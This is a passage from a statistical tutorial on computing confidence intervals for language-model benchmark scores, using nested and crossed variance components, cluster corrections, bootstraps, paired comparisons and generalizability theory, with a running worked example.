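$$\hat V = \hat\sigma_a^2\sum_i w_i^2 + \hat\sigma_b^2\sum_i w_i^2 q_i + \hat\sigma_e^2\sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{n_i}, \qquad q_i = \sum_j \frac{n_{ij}^2}{n_i^2}$$

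The recipe has six steps:

1. Choose the mean to report and write down its weights.
2. Estimate the three components, keeping any negative values.
3. Put the estimates into the formula. The square root of $\hat V$ is the standard error.
4. Replace each component with its formula in terms of the mean squares. This turns $\hat V$ into a sum $g_1 MS_{\text{task}} + g_2 MS_{\text{prompt}} + g_3 MS_{\text{within}}$.
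5. Find the degrees of freedom by Satterthwaite's rule, given below.
6. Multiply the standard error by the 97.5% point of the t distribution with those degrees of freedom, and go that far either side of the mean.

Satterthwaite's rule for this sum is

$$\nu = \frac{\hat V^2}{\sum_l (g_l MS_l)^2/\nu_l}$$

where $\nu_l$ is the degrees of freedom of each mean square. The t distribution has wider tails than the normal because it allows for error in the standard error itself.

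For the pooled mean of 0.719, the three sums in the formula are 0.344, 0.141 and 0.00625, so

$$\hat V = 0.0291 \times 0.344 + 0.0085 \times 0.141 + 0.1768 \times 0.00625 = 0.0123$$

The standard error is 0.111, while the pooled standard error is only 0.036. A clustered standard error allows responses in the same group to be correlated. To compute it, we add up the residuals in each group (the distances of its scores from the pooled mean), square each group's total, sum the squares, take the square root and divide by the 160 responses. The result is 0.065 when the groups are prompts and 0.080 when they are tasks.

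In terms of mean squares, $\hat V$ is $0.00982\,MS_{\text{task}} - 0.00083\,MS_{\text{prompt}} - 0.00274\,MS_{\text{within}}$. The first term is 0.0131 and the other two are tiny, so the degrees of freedom are close to those of the task mean square:

$$\nu = \frac{0.0123^2}{0.0131^2/3 + 0.0003^2/5 + 0.0005^2/151} \approx 2.7$$

The value of 2.7 is still slightly too high. Because the tasks differ in size, the task mean square has about 2.6 effective degrees of freedom instead of 3, and correcting for this lowers the value to about 2.3.

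With 2.7 degrees of freedom the critical value is about 3.4, and the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.10. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) uses a method for proportions that is better than cutting the interval off at 1, the highest possible score. It starts from an effective sample size, which is the number of independent responses with the same success rate that would give the same variance, 0.0123. Here that is $0.719 \times 0.281/0.0123$, or about 16, so the 160 responses carry about as much information about the wider domain as 16 independent ones. Multiplying by $(1.96/3.4)^2$ to allow for the few degrees of freedom reduces the effective sample size to about 5.4. Using this in the Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that always stays between 0 and 1, gives 0.32 to 0.93.

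The standard error of the equal-task mean, 0.625, is simpler to compute. The variance of the four task means is 0.0375, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.0375/4} = 0.097$. Computing it from the variance components instead gives 0.099, with 3.2 degrees of freedom. A t interval with 3 degrees of freedom runs from about 0.32 to 0.93. This interval is very wide, but a much narrower one would not be justified with only four tasks whose scores range from 40% to 85%.

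### What the components add to the spread of task means

In a balanced design, the recipe reduces to that simple calculation. The variance of the mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{IJ} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{IJn} = \frac{E[MS_{\text{task}}]}{IJn}$$

When we put in the ANOVA estimates, the prompt and within-prompt mean squares cancel and only $MS_{\text{task}}/(IJn)$ remains. This is the variance of the task means divided by the number of tasks, so we can get the same error bar without estimating any components. The degrees of freedom are exactly $I - 1$, and with normal data the t interval has exactly the stated coverage.

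The equal-task mean has nearly the same property in unbalanced designs. If the task means are independent and have the same expected value, their sample variance is an unbiased estimate of the average of their true variances. Dividing it by $I$ gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of the equal-task mean, however unequal the tasks are. The compromise estimate of 0.0274 for the between-task variance, which weights the task means equally, reproduces the 0.097 exactly, because the formula adds back the noise that the estimator subtracted. Unequal noise makes the t distribution only approximate, but the estimated variances of the four task means in the running data are similar, from 0.035 to 0.042.

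The pooled mean gives Task 3 extra weight, and a standard error based only on the spread of task means doesn't account for that. One built from the variance components does, provided that task size is unrelated to difficulty. If they are related, the pooled mean is a biased estimate of $\mu$, and changing the standard error can't correct the bias.

The variance components also give error bars for narrower claims. If the tasks stay the same but the prompts and items are new, we drop the between-task term, and the standard error of the pooled mean is 0.048. If the prompts also stay the same and only the items are new, we drop the prompt term too, and the standard error is 0.033. The task means alone are not enough to separate these components.

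To plan a study, Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides each estimated component by the number of levels a proposed design would average over, and so projects the standard error before anyone collects the data. In the running data, the same arithmetic attributes 81% of $\hat V$ to tasks, 10% to prompts and 9% to responses, so more responses would barely narrow the interval.

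When a benchmark has few tasks, one might also use the between-task variance estimated from an earlier version with many. That estimate would have more degrees of freedom, but using it assumes that the old and new tasks vary equally in difficulty.

If the between-task estimate in a balanced design is slightly negative, setting it to zero replaces the task mean square with the slightly larger prompt mean square, so the standard error rises. But if the analyst also uses the prompt degrees of freedom, the critical value falls, and the interval can become narrower. Keeping the negative estimate and $I - 1$ degrees of freedom avoids this.

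### Why clustered standard errors fall short with few tasks

The clustered standard error treats whole tasks as the independent units, but at 0.080 it is still well below the 0.111 from the components. It comes out low because it measures each task's distance from a pooled mean that includes that task's own responses. Task 3 averages 0.85, and the other three tasks together average 0.5875. Because Task 3 has half of the responses, the pooled mean of 0.719 is halfway between these two averages. Task 3 is therefore 0.131 from the pooled mean, but 0.263 from the average of the other tasks.

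*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) describes three corrections for this, which econometricians call CV1, CV2 and CV3. For a simple mean, CV1 multiplies the variance by $I/(I-1)$, and CV2 divides each task's squared residual total by $1 - w_i$, which enlarges the contribution of big tasks most. CV3 is a jackknife that recalculates the mean with each task left out in turn and bases the variance on how far the mean moves. The last column below assumes that the ANOVA estimates are the true components.

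| Method | Standard error of the pooled mean | Average share of the true variance |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered, uncorrected | 0.080 | 52% |
| CV1 | 0.092 | 69% |
| CV2 | 0.105 | 84% |
| CV3 | 0.122 | 107% |
| Components | 0.111 | 100% |

CV1 is by far the most widely used, but it can't correct the distortion caused by one dominant task. MacKinnon and colleagues report simulation evidence that CV3 usually gives the most reliable tests, though it is sometimes too conservative. Leaving out groups one at a time also takes little computation. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) gives a way to compute CV3 even for very large samples with many groups.

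A corrected standard error still needs the right critical value. In a balanced benchmark with four tasks and normal data, the uncorrected standard error with the usual 1.96 gives 81% coverage. All three corrections are identical in that case and raise coverage to 86%. Coverage reaches 95% only when we also replace 1.96 with 3.18, the t value for 3 degrees of freedom. Messing reports a similar shortfall for component-based intervals that use 1.96, with coverage falling to between 80% and 90% when a factor has few levels, such as three prompts. He addresses this with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data sets from the fitted model instead of relying on the normal critical value.

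Counting the groups isn't enough to choose the critical value, as *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (2016) warns. In its empirical examples, adjusting the degrees of freedom mattered more than correcting the variance. In the running data, if all task means were equally variable, Satterthwaite's rule would give the CV2 estimate about 1.5 degrees of freedom, compared with 3 for four equal tasks. The CV2 estimate depends heavily on how far Task 3 happens to lie from the other tasks.

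The component method does better here because it uses all four tasks to estimate one common between-task variance. However, it requires the nested model to be roughly right, whereas clustered standard errors allow any pattern of correlation and unequal variance within a task. There is little reason to accept this extra assumption with several dozen tasks of similar size. It is more useful with four unequal tasks, because the clustered estimate then rests on very little information, even after I/(I−1) or a similar correction, and assuming the nested model makes up for some of what is missing.

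### Which levels to resample

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new data sets from the observed one, with replacement, and recalculating the score each time. Two versions are common for nested data. The cluster bootstrap draws whole tasks and keeps all the prompts and responses in each. The hierarchical bootstrap draws tasks, then prompts within each drawn task, then responses within each drawn prompt.

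Leaving out the upper levels does far more harm than choosing the wrong version. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested this on simulated results modelled on DigiWorld, their benchmark of 387 kinds of task in 15 mobile apps. When they resampled only repeated attempts, nominal 95% intervals covered the true score 17% of the time. Also resampling the configurations, such as an app's data and visual theme, raised coverage to 56%, and resampling the kinds of task as well raised it to 95%. They did not resample the apps, which they regard as a fixed, hand-picked set, so the 95% applies to the average over those 15 apps. The intervals would be too narrow for a claim about apps in general.

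Two simulation studies disagree about which version is better. The job-search company Indeed simulated a language model that labelled 100 to 400 inputs up to five times each. The cluster bootstrap covered the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while the hierarchical one covered it about 99% of the time with much wider intervals. Anglin simulated 5 to 50 people who each wrote about 30 texts, with a classifier that was right 90% of the time on average. With 20 people, the cluster bootstrap covered the true value 91.7% of the time and the hierarchical one 94.7%. (Both versions included an artificial extra person with one right and one wrong answer, which makes intervals more reliable when scores are close to 100%.)

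The algebra for a balanced design with one level of groups reconciles them. Let $V$ be the true variance of the mean of $I$ groups with $m$ responses each, and let $r$ be the share of $V$ that comes from response noise. On average, the two bootstrap variances are

$$\text{cluster: } \left(1 - \frac{1}{I}\right)V \qquad\qquad \text{hierarchical: } \left(1 - \frac{1}{I} + r\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)\right)V$$

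The cluster bootstrap gives a standard error that is too small by the same factor as an uncorrected clustered standard error. The hierarchical bootstrap counts response noise twice, because the group means already contain it and the second round of resampling adds more.

In Indeed's simulation, with 200 inputs and five runs each, almost all the variance was response noise, and the hierarchical intervals were 31% wider than the cluster intervals, as the formulas predict. In Anglin's simulation with 20 people, response noise was about a quarter of the variance. Double counting it made the standard error about 8% too large. The hierarchical bootstrap still did well because this error nearly offset another, the lack of a t critical value, which would have widened the interval by 7%. With three texts per person, response noise was a larger share of the variance, and Anglin found the hierarchical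 version too cautious.

The same thing happens with the equal-task mean in the running data. The cluster bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.084 and the hierarchical one about 0.101, compared with 0.097 from the task means. Neither bootstrap gives a good interval. Ignoring order, there are only 35 ways to draw four tasks from four with replacement, and the middle 95% of the resulting means runs from 0.475 to 0.775, about half the width of the t interval.

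When there are only a few groups, the effective-sample-size method did better in Anglin's simulations. With 20 people and 30 texts each, adjusting only for the correlation within people gave 93.0% coverage, and also adjusting for the degrees of freedom gave 94.7%. Ignoring the grouping gave about 65%.

Resampling at every level causes a further problem if we bootstrap the variance components themselves. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) points out that the same response can appear twice in a group, which makes the group's responses look more alike than they are. This biases the estimated correlation upward, most of all in small groups. The paper recommends resampling only the top level, even when there are three levels.

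### Comparing two models on the same items

Error bars on single scores are a poor guide to whether one model is better than another, because both models usually face the same tasks, prompts and items. A hard task lowers both scores and has much less effect on the difference. We can therefore subtract one model's score from the other's on each item and treat the differences as the data:

$$d_{ijk} = \delta + \alpha_i + \beta_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

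Here $\delta$ is the mean difference over the wider domain, and the other terms are the task, prompt and response effects on the difference. The mean squares, variance components and t interval follow as before, but each difference can be −1, 0 or 1.

We can write each model's task effect as a shared difficulty $h_i$ plus an effect specific to that model, $g_i^A$ or $g_i^B$. The shared difficulty cancels when we subtract, leaving $\alpha_i = g_i^A - g_i^B$. This model-by-task component is large if one model is relatively good at allergens and the other at converting measures. Its contribution to the variance of the mean difference shrinks only with more tasks. The component can arise even when both models are good at the same kinds of task, because on a very easy task both score near 100% and can't differ much, while on a harder task the better model can pull ahead.

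Suppose that a second model answers the same 160 items as the first:

| Task | First model | Second model | Only first right | Only second right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28/40 | 26/40 | 5 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8/20 | 9/20 | 2 | 3 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 68/80 | 60/80 | 9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 11/20 | 8/20 | 4 | 1 | 0.15 |

The equal-task difference is 0.0625. If the models had answered unrelated sets of tasks, its standard error would be 0.127. Estimated from the spread of the four paired differences, the standard error is 0.043, a third as large. But with 3 degrees of freedom the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.20, so it's unclear which model is better.

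Ignoring the tasks would lead to a firmer conclusion. The pooled difference is 0.075, and treating the 160 paired differences as independent gives a standard error of 0.033 and an interval from 0.01 to 0.14. With only four tasks, however, we can't rule out a large model-by-task component. Its estimate is slightly negative, because the task differences have an observed variance of 0.007 and response noise alone would produce about 0.008, but the 95% interval for their total variance reaches 0.10. A clustered standard error computed from the paired differences, for which Miller gives a formula, doesn't account for this uncertainty. It comes to 0.023, smaller than the pooled figure, because the four task differences happen to be close together.

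Wang measured how much pairing reduces the variance on many real benchmarks, using all pairs of models. He calls the variation from the choice of questions "data noise" and a model's inconsistency on any one question "prediction noise". For two models with similar accuracy $p$ and one answer per question, the variance of the paired difference was usually close to $p(1-p)$, half the $2p(1-p)$ expected without pairing.

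The half follows if both models have the same chance $u$ of answering a given question correctly, and $u$ varies between questions according to a beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$, which puts most questions near 0 or 1. Half of each model's variance then comes from differences between questions, and half from variation in its answers to the same question. Pairing removes only the between-question half. Wang found exceptions on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where models near chance level had noise closer to that of independent answers.

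Because prediction noise usually dominated the paired difference, averaging several answers per question helped a lot. Wang's example is HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, for two models near 50%:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
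| Paired, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Estimating the small data noise that remains requires the same kind of subtraction that the ANOVA estimators use. With five answers per question on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the uncorrected estimate of paired data variance had a relative error of about 70%, even when Wang resampled 2,000 questions. Subtracting the leftover prediction noise reduced the error to an acceptable level.

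Wang also explains why a leaderboard generally can't give each model one paired error bar. Two models may be nearly identical but very different from the baseline. Their intervals against the baseline would then be wide, even though the difference between the two models is known precisely.

For simplicity, his analysis ignores clustering and treats questions as independent. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) tested for clustering on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. He compared each of the top ten models on one leaderboard with the next, and used one-way ANOVA to estimate the correlation of each pair's differences within subjects. The median correlation was only 0.001, but with an average of 859 questions per subject, even small correlations matter. With $m$ questions in each subject and a correlation of $\rho$, clustering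 multiplies the variance of the mean difference by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, a correlation of about 0.036 multiplied it by 31.5.

Kotawala calls a gap unresolved if the benchmark has fewer questions than a test would need to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time. Treating the questions as independent left four of the nine gaps unresolved, and correcting for subjects left six. Detecting the 6.6-point gap between fourth and fifth place would require 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 once subjects count as clusters. The extra variance came from the subjects rather than the method, because the correlations vanished and the number of unresolved gaps returned to four when he assigned questions to 14 random groups instead.

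If anything, the correction is too small. It uses the average subject size for $m$, but larger subjects have more weight in a pooled mean, so the formula should use $\sum_i n_i^2/N$ instead. In the running data, this is 55 responses, while the average task has 40. The correction also uses normal critical values, although 14 subjects give only 13 degrees of freedom. Both objections apply only if the claim extends beyond these 14 subjects.

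Averaging more answers per question does not reduce a model-by-task component. The same applies when we compare two ways of prompting one model. Indeed made this comparison on MMLU-Pro, running each question five times with a request to reason step by step and five times with a request for a direct answer, then resampling whole questions. For Llama 3 8B, reasoning raised the mathematics score by 7.6 points (interval 5.7 to 9.5) but lowered the biology score by 17.4 points (14.8 to 19.9). Formatting failures may explain much of the biology result, since 31% of the reasoning responses there had no answer in the required form. Both intervals are narrow, but we can infer very little from two subjects with opposite effects about how reasoning would change this model's score on a third.

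## What goes wrong when prompts or items are not truly nested?

In the running data, every prompt has its own items and every task has its own prompts. Benchmark builders often reuse items across prompts and prompts across tasks. Someone with ten questions about allergens will usually ask all ten under every wording, and someone with three templates will often use them for every task. Sharing items distorts the variance components but leaves the error bar on the overall mean right on average, while sharing templates makes that error bar too small.

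### The same items under every prompt

Suppose each of $I$ tasks has $J$ prompts and $K$ items, and the model answers every item once under every prompt. Item difficulty now recurs from prompt to prompt, so it needs its own term:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + b_{ij} + c_{ik} + r_{ijk}$$

Here $c_{ik}$, with variance $\sigma_c^2$, is the amount by which item $k$ of task $i$ raises or lowers the score under every prompt, and $r_{ijk}$, with variance $\sigma_r^2$, is the remainder. In a truly nested design the two always occur together, so $\sigma_e^2 = \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_r^2$.

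An analyst who overlooks the sharing will compute the usual three mean squares, but two of them no longer have the expected values that the nested formulas assume:

| Mean square | Expected value if items are nested | Expected value if items are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | $JK\sigma_a^2 + K\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_r^2$ | $JK\sigma_a^2 + K\sigma_b^2 + J\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_r^2$ |
| Prompts | $K\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_r^2$ | $K\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_r^2$ |
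| Within prompts | $\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_r^2$ | $\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_r^2$ |

The prompt row loses $\sigma_c^2$ because all the prompts of a task have the same average item difficulty, which cancels when we compare prompts. In the task row, $\sigma_c^2$ gains a factor of $J$ because repeating the same items under another prompt doesn't average out their difficulty.

Putting the last column into the nested formulas gives

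$$E[\hat\sigma_b^2] = \frac{E[MS_{\text{prompt}}] - E[MS_{\text{within}}]}{K} = \sigma_b^2 - \frac{\sigma_c^2}{K}$$

$$E[\hat\sigma_a^2] = \frac{E[MS_{\text{task}}] - E[MS_{\text{prompt}}]}{JK} = \sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{K}$$

So the between-prompt estimate is too low by the item variance divided by $K$, and the between-task estimate is too high by the same amount. If two prompts share only some of their items, the bias is proportional to the fraction they share.

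The error bar on the overall mean survives. In a balanced design it depends only on $MS_{\text{task}}/(IJK)$, whose expected value is now

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{IJ} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{IK} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{IJK}$$

This is exactly the variance of the mean when prompts share items. Different tasks still share no prompts or items, so the spread of their means still reflects every source of variation in the score.

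Narrower claims don't have this protection. If the item variance is 0.10, the remainder is 0.08 and the true between-prompt variance is 0.005, with ten items and four prompts in each task, the nested estimate of between-prompt variance will average $0.005 - 0.10/10 = -0.005$. Adding tasks or prompts reduces the spread of the estimate but not this bias. An analyst who sets the negative estimate to zero will conclude that wording doesn't matter. If the claim is about the same tasks with new prompts and new items, the nested components give a standard error about half the correct one, because they leave out $\sigma_c^2/(IK)$.

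Task 2 of the running data can show the same thing on a small scale. Its prompts scored 5/10 and 3/10. Suppose both prompts had used the same ten items, and the model got three right under both, two right only under the first and five wrong under both. The prompt scores have a variance of 0.02. The task's own within-prompt mean square is 0.256, so a nested analysis subtracts 0.0256 for noise and estimates the between-prompt variance as −0.0056. But eight of the ten items came out the same under both prompts, so the comparison is much less noisy than that. Once we remove item difficulty, the remaining mean square is 0.089, the noise is 0.0089 and the estimate is +0.0111.

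### Repairing the analysis for shared items

The repair is to split the old within-prompt sum of squares into a part for items and a remainder. This gives four mean squares.

| Mean square | Degrees of freedom | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | $I-1$ | $\sigma_r^2 + K\sigma_b^2 + J\sigma_c^2 + JK\sigma_a^2$ |
| Prompts within tasks | $I(J-1)$ | $\sigma_r^2 + K\sigma_b^2$ |
| Items within tasks | $I(K-1)$ | $\sigma_r^2 + J\sigma_c^2$ |
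| Remainder | $I(J-1)(K-1)$ | $\sigma_r^2$ |

The between-prompt variance is now the prompt mean square minus the remainder, divided by $K$. The between-task variance is

$$\hat\sigma_a^2 = \frac{MS_{\text{task}} - MS_{\text{prompt}} - MS_{\text{item}} + MS_{\text{remainder}}}{JK}$$

We add the remainder back because both of the mean squares we subtract contain it.

The remaining variance combines the effect of an item happening to suit one wording with inconsistency in the model's answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* explains that with only one response per combination, you can't distinguish a real interaction from a lucky guess. The same applies to *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which runs every item once under every perturbation. You can still compute the error bar on the mean without separating the two sources.

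### The same templates for every task

Now suppose each task has its own items, but the same $J$ templates serve every task, with $n$ responses for each combination. A template that confuses the model about the answer format will probably hurt it on all the tasks. We therefore split the prompt effect into a part $t_j$ that template $j$ brings to every task, with variance $\sigma_t^2$, and a part $b_{ij}$ that is specific to the combination:

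$$y_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + t_j + b_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

$$\text{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{IJ} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{IJn}$$

The common part adds the template variance divided by the number of templates. The number of tasks doesn't appear in that term.

The nested error bar entirely omits the variance from shared templates. Every task mean contains the same average template effect, so differences between task means don't reflect it, and $MS_{\text{task}}/(IJn)$ estimates only the other three terms. The omission is hard to see from the nested variance components. They count $\sigma_t^2$ as between-prompt variance, which makes the between-task estimate too low by $\sigma_t^2/J$, and the two errors cancel in the formula for the variance of the mean. Clustering by task or resampling whole tasks omits the same variance, because both methods assume that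 tasks are independent.

We can rearrange the running data to see how much this could matter. Suppose two templates had produced eight of the nine prompts, as shown below (the middle prompt of Task 3 is left out).

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| Template B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.500 |

Averaging the two templates gives task means of 0.70, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.55, an overall mean of 0.61 and a nested standard error of 0.088. But Template A scores 20 to 30 points higher than Template B on every task, so a third template might well move all four tasks together. The estimated template variance is 0.025. Adding half of that to the variance of the mean raises the standard error to 0.142. This standard error has only about 2.3 degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval would extend roughly 0.55 either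 way, covering nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

The problem gets worse as the number of tasks grows. If the effects of three templates have a standard deviation of only 3 points and the task means have a variance of 0.03, then with 100 tasks the nested standard error is 1.7 points and the true one is 2.4, so a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 83% of the time. With 1,000 tasks the nested standard error falls to 0.5 points while the true one is still 1.8, and coverage drops to about 45%. Messing also found that the coverage of naive intervals fell as the number of comparisons grew in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers.

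Psychologists know this problem well, with participants in place of tasks and stimuli in place of templates. In simulations by Westfall and colleagues with moderate variation between stimuli, allowing for that variation cut the standardized effect by 17% on average with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, but by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when participants all see the same stimuli, the chance of detecting a real effect typically levels off below 100% however many participants take part, at a level that depends on the sample of stimuli.

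### Repairing the analysis for shared templates

Here we split the nested prompt sum of squares in two, one part for templates and one for the task-by-template interaction.

| Mean square | Degrees of freedom | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | $I-1$ | $\sigma_e^2 + n\sigma_b^2 + Jn\sigma_a^2$ |
| Templates | $J-1$ | $\sigma_e^2 + n\sigma_b^2 + In\sigma_t^2$ |
| Task by template | $(I-1)(J-1)$ | $\sigma_e^2 + n\sigma_b^2$ |
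| Within combinations | $IJ(n-1)$ | $\sigma_e^2$ |

The variance of the mean is then

$$\hat V = \frac{MS_{\text{task}} + MS_{\text{template}} - MS_{\text{task×template}}}{IJn}$$

If templates and items are both shared, so that every item appears under every template, the same formula works with $K$ in place of $n$.

A benchmark that uses one template throughout has no template mean square, so no analysis can estimate $\sigma_t^2$ from its data. Researchers can either limit their claim to that template or use an estimate from a study that varied the wording.

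The other remedy is to write new templates for every task. Westfall and colleagues note that the simple analysis is correct if every participant gets a unique set of stimuli. Likewise, if each task has its own templates, the common term becomes $\sigma_t^2/(IJ)$ and the spread of task means includes it.

### Generalizability theory

Researchers in educational testing have long analyzed such designs systematically using generalizability theory, which studies how far a score obtained under one set of conditions carries over to others we would accept just as readily. Lee Cronbach and colleagues gave the first comprehensive account in 1972. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025), a teaching module that first appeared in 1992, introduces the theory with an invented writing test in which students answer essay questions and raters mark them.

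The questions and raters are the facets, the conditions over which we want to generalize. The G study estimates a variance component for every facet and every combination. In a fully crossed design, each estimate is a sum or difference of mean squares, as in the two repairs above. The D study then uses the components to project the error of a planned test, as Messing does for benchmarks.

In Brennan's example, the variance between students is 0.25. A further variance of 0.15 arises because different questions suit different students, 0.04 because different raters favour different students, and the remainder is 0.12. If all students answer three questions and the same two raters mark everything, the error variance for ranking students is $0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09$. The generalizability coefficient, the share of variance that reflects real differences between students, is $0.25/(0.25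 + 0.09)$, or 0.74. Using a different pair of raters for each question lowers the error variance to 0.077, because the rater effect is averaged over six raters instead of two. Writing new templates for each task reduces error in the same way.

Brennan also notes that variance components from a crossed study can predict how a nested design would perform, because the nested rater component is the sum of the rater and rater-by-question components. Nested data give only that sum, so they cannot predict how a crossed design would perform. A pilot study that crosses prompts with items and tasks therefore leaves more design options open.

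### A worked model: prompts, models and runs

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the theory to language models that act as raters. The data are simulated. Three models score 120 written requests by learners of English from 0 to 5 under four versions of the prompt, with five runs of each combination, for a total of 7,200 ratings. Requests, prompts and models are crossed, and runs are nested within each combination.

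| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Prompts | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Models | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Request by prompt | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Request by model | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Prompt by model | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Request by prompt by model | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Runs and remainder | 0.108 | 6.7% |

The usual check, agreement between runs of one model with one prompt, was 0.91 to 0.94, but the generalizability coefficient for a single rating was only 0.74. Agreement between runs is higher because it counts everything that repeats as signal, including quirks specific to one model with one prompt. If we count the three interactions with requests as signal, the coefficient calculated from the table is 0.93.

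Increasing the number of runs from one to five raised the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78. Four ratings spread over two prompts and two models gave a coefficient of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for four prompts and one model. With four prompts, three models and one run, the coefficient was 0.93, or 0.98 if the claim concerns only those three models.

These coefficients concern the ranking of requests, but for a benchmark the average usually matters more. The formula for the variance of the average of all 7,200 ratings divides each component by its own count (120 for requests, 4 for prompts and 3 for models). Prompts and models then account for 79% of that variance, although together they make up only 8% of the variance of a single rating. The study also estimated these two components least precisely, with 95% intervals of 0.016 to 0.996 for prompts and 0.020 to 4.136 for models.

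Kishore deliberately made the simulated models give longer requests higher scores than human raters did. The variance analysis counted this error as real variation between requests, as it would any error that every prompt and model shares. Only a comparison with the human ratings, which were outside the design, revealed the error.

The method extends to more facets, but the analysis becomes more complex. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) crosses 300 people, two writing tasks, six text encoders and four scoring methods, which gives 15 variance components. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) crosses classroom transcripts, rating items, models and prompting strategies, and finds that the choice of model and prompt reliably explains only 15% of the error in judging which teachers help pupils learn most.

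### Missing cells

A lost response only changes a count in a nested design, but in a crossed design it also makes comparisons between prompts unfair. Suppose the scoring program can't read two of the answers to Task 2's second prompt, both on items that the model got wrong. Its score rises from 3/10 to 3/8 because the prompt is now scored on an easier set of items than the first prompt.

Gaps that occur at random cause trouble too, because the sums of squares no longer separate. Smith and Kline (2025), in *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses*, work through Henderson's butterfat records: 57 cows from four herds, three sires and four years, with many empty combinations. In the first year every cow had the same sire, and so did every cow in the fourth. A comparison of years is therefore partly a comparison of sires. In Henderson's Method 1, the coefficient of the sire variance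 is 39.2 in the sum for years and 19.1 in the sum for the overall mean. With complete, balanced data the two would be equal and would cancel. Here the difference has to stay in the equations, which we then solve together. (Method 3 is the alternative, with its ambiguity about the order of fitting.)

Gao and Owen (2016), in *Efficient moment calculations for variance components*, give moment estimators for two crossed factors with any pattern of random gaps. For prompts and items within one task, the estimators use three quantities: the spread of scores within each item, which estimates prompt variance plus remainder; the spread within each prompt, which estimates item variance plus remainder; and the overall spread, which supplies the third equation. Their formula for the variance of the mean replaces $1/J$ with the sum of the squared shares of the data that each level supplies. This sum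 can be much larger than $1/J$ when levels are used unevenly. In the Netflix data set of 100 million ratings, the 17,770 films count as only about 1,800 for this purpose because some have so many more ratings than others.

A few ratings missing at random do little harm. When Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings at random, no component changed by more than 0.001. But these methods all assume that missing ratings are unrelated to the scores, and unreadable answers may well cluster on hard items. If failing to answer in the required form should count against the model, unreadable answers can be scored as wrong, which keeps the design complete.

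### Telling which design a benchmark has

The test for nesting needs only a list of responses with the item, prompt and task for each. The design is nested if each item appears under only one prompt and each prompt template appears in only one task. Templates should be compared by their text, ignoring words that only name the task, because "prompt 1" may be worded differently in two tasks. A fixed instruction added to every question in the benchmark, such as "Answer in one word", is a shared template even if the text around it differs.

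| Prompts per item | Tasks per template | Design | Nested error bar on the overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one | Always one | Nested | Right |
| More than one | Always one | Items shared | Right on average, but the components are wrong |
| Always one | More than one | Templates shared | Too small |
| More than one | More than one | Both shared | Too small, and the components are wrong |

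If any prompts or items are shared and some combinations occur more often than others, the design is unbalanced, and the formulas for complete data no longer apply exactly.

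## When is a likelihood or Bayesian fit better?

Shared templates, shared items and missing cells each need their own moment equations, but a likelihood fit handles all of them with one procedure. The analyst specifies a full probability model for the scores, and software searches for the variance components that fit best. A Bayesian fit uses the same kind of model but returns a distribution of plausible values for each component. Both need stronger assumptions than the ANOVA estimators, which use only means and variances.

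### Maximum likelihood and REML

Suppose the effects in the nested model are normal. For any trial values of $\mu$ and the three variance components, the model then gives a probability density for the 160 scores in the running data. Maximum likelihood (ML) chooses the values that make this density highest. If $\mathbf{V}$ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the scores and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, ML maximises

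$$\log L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log|\mathbf{V}| + (\mathbf{y}-\mu\mathbf{1})^\top\mathbf{V}^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mu\mathbf{1})\right] + \text{constant}$$

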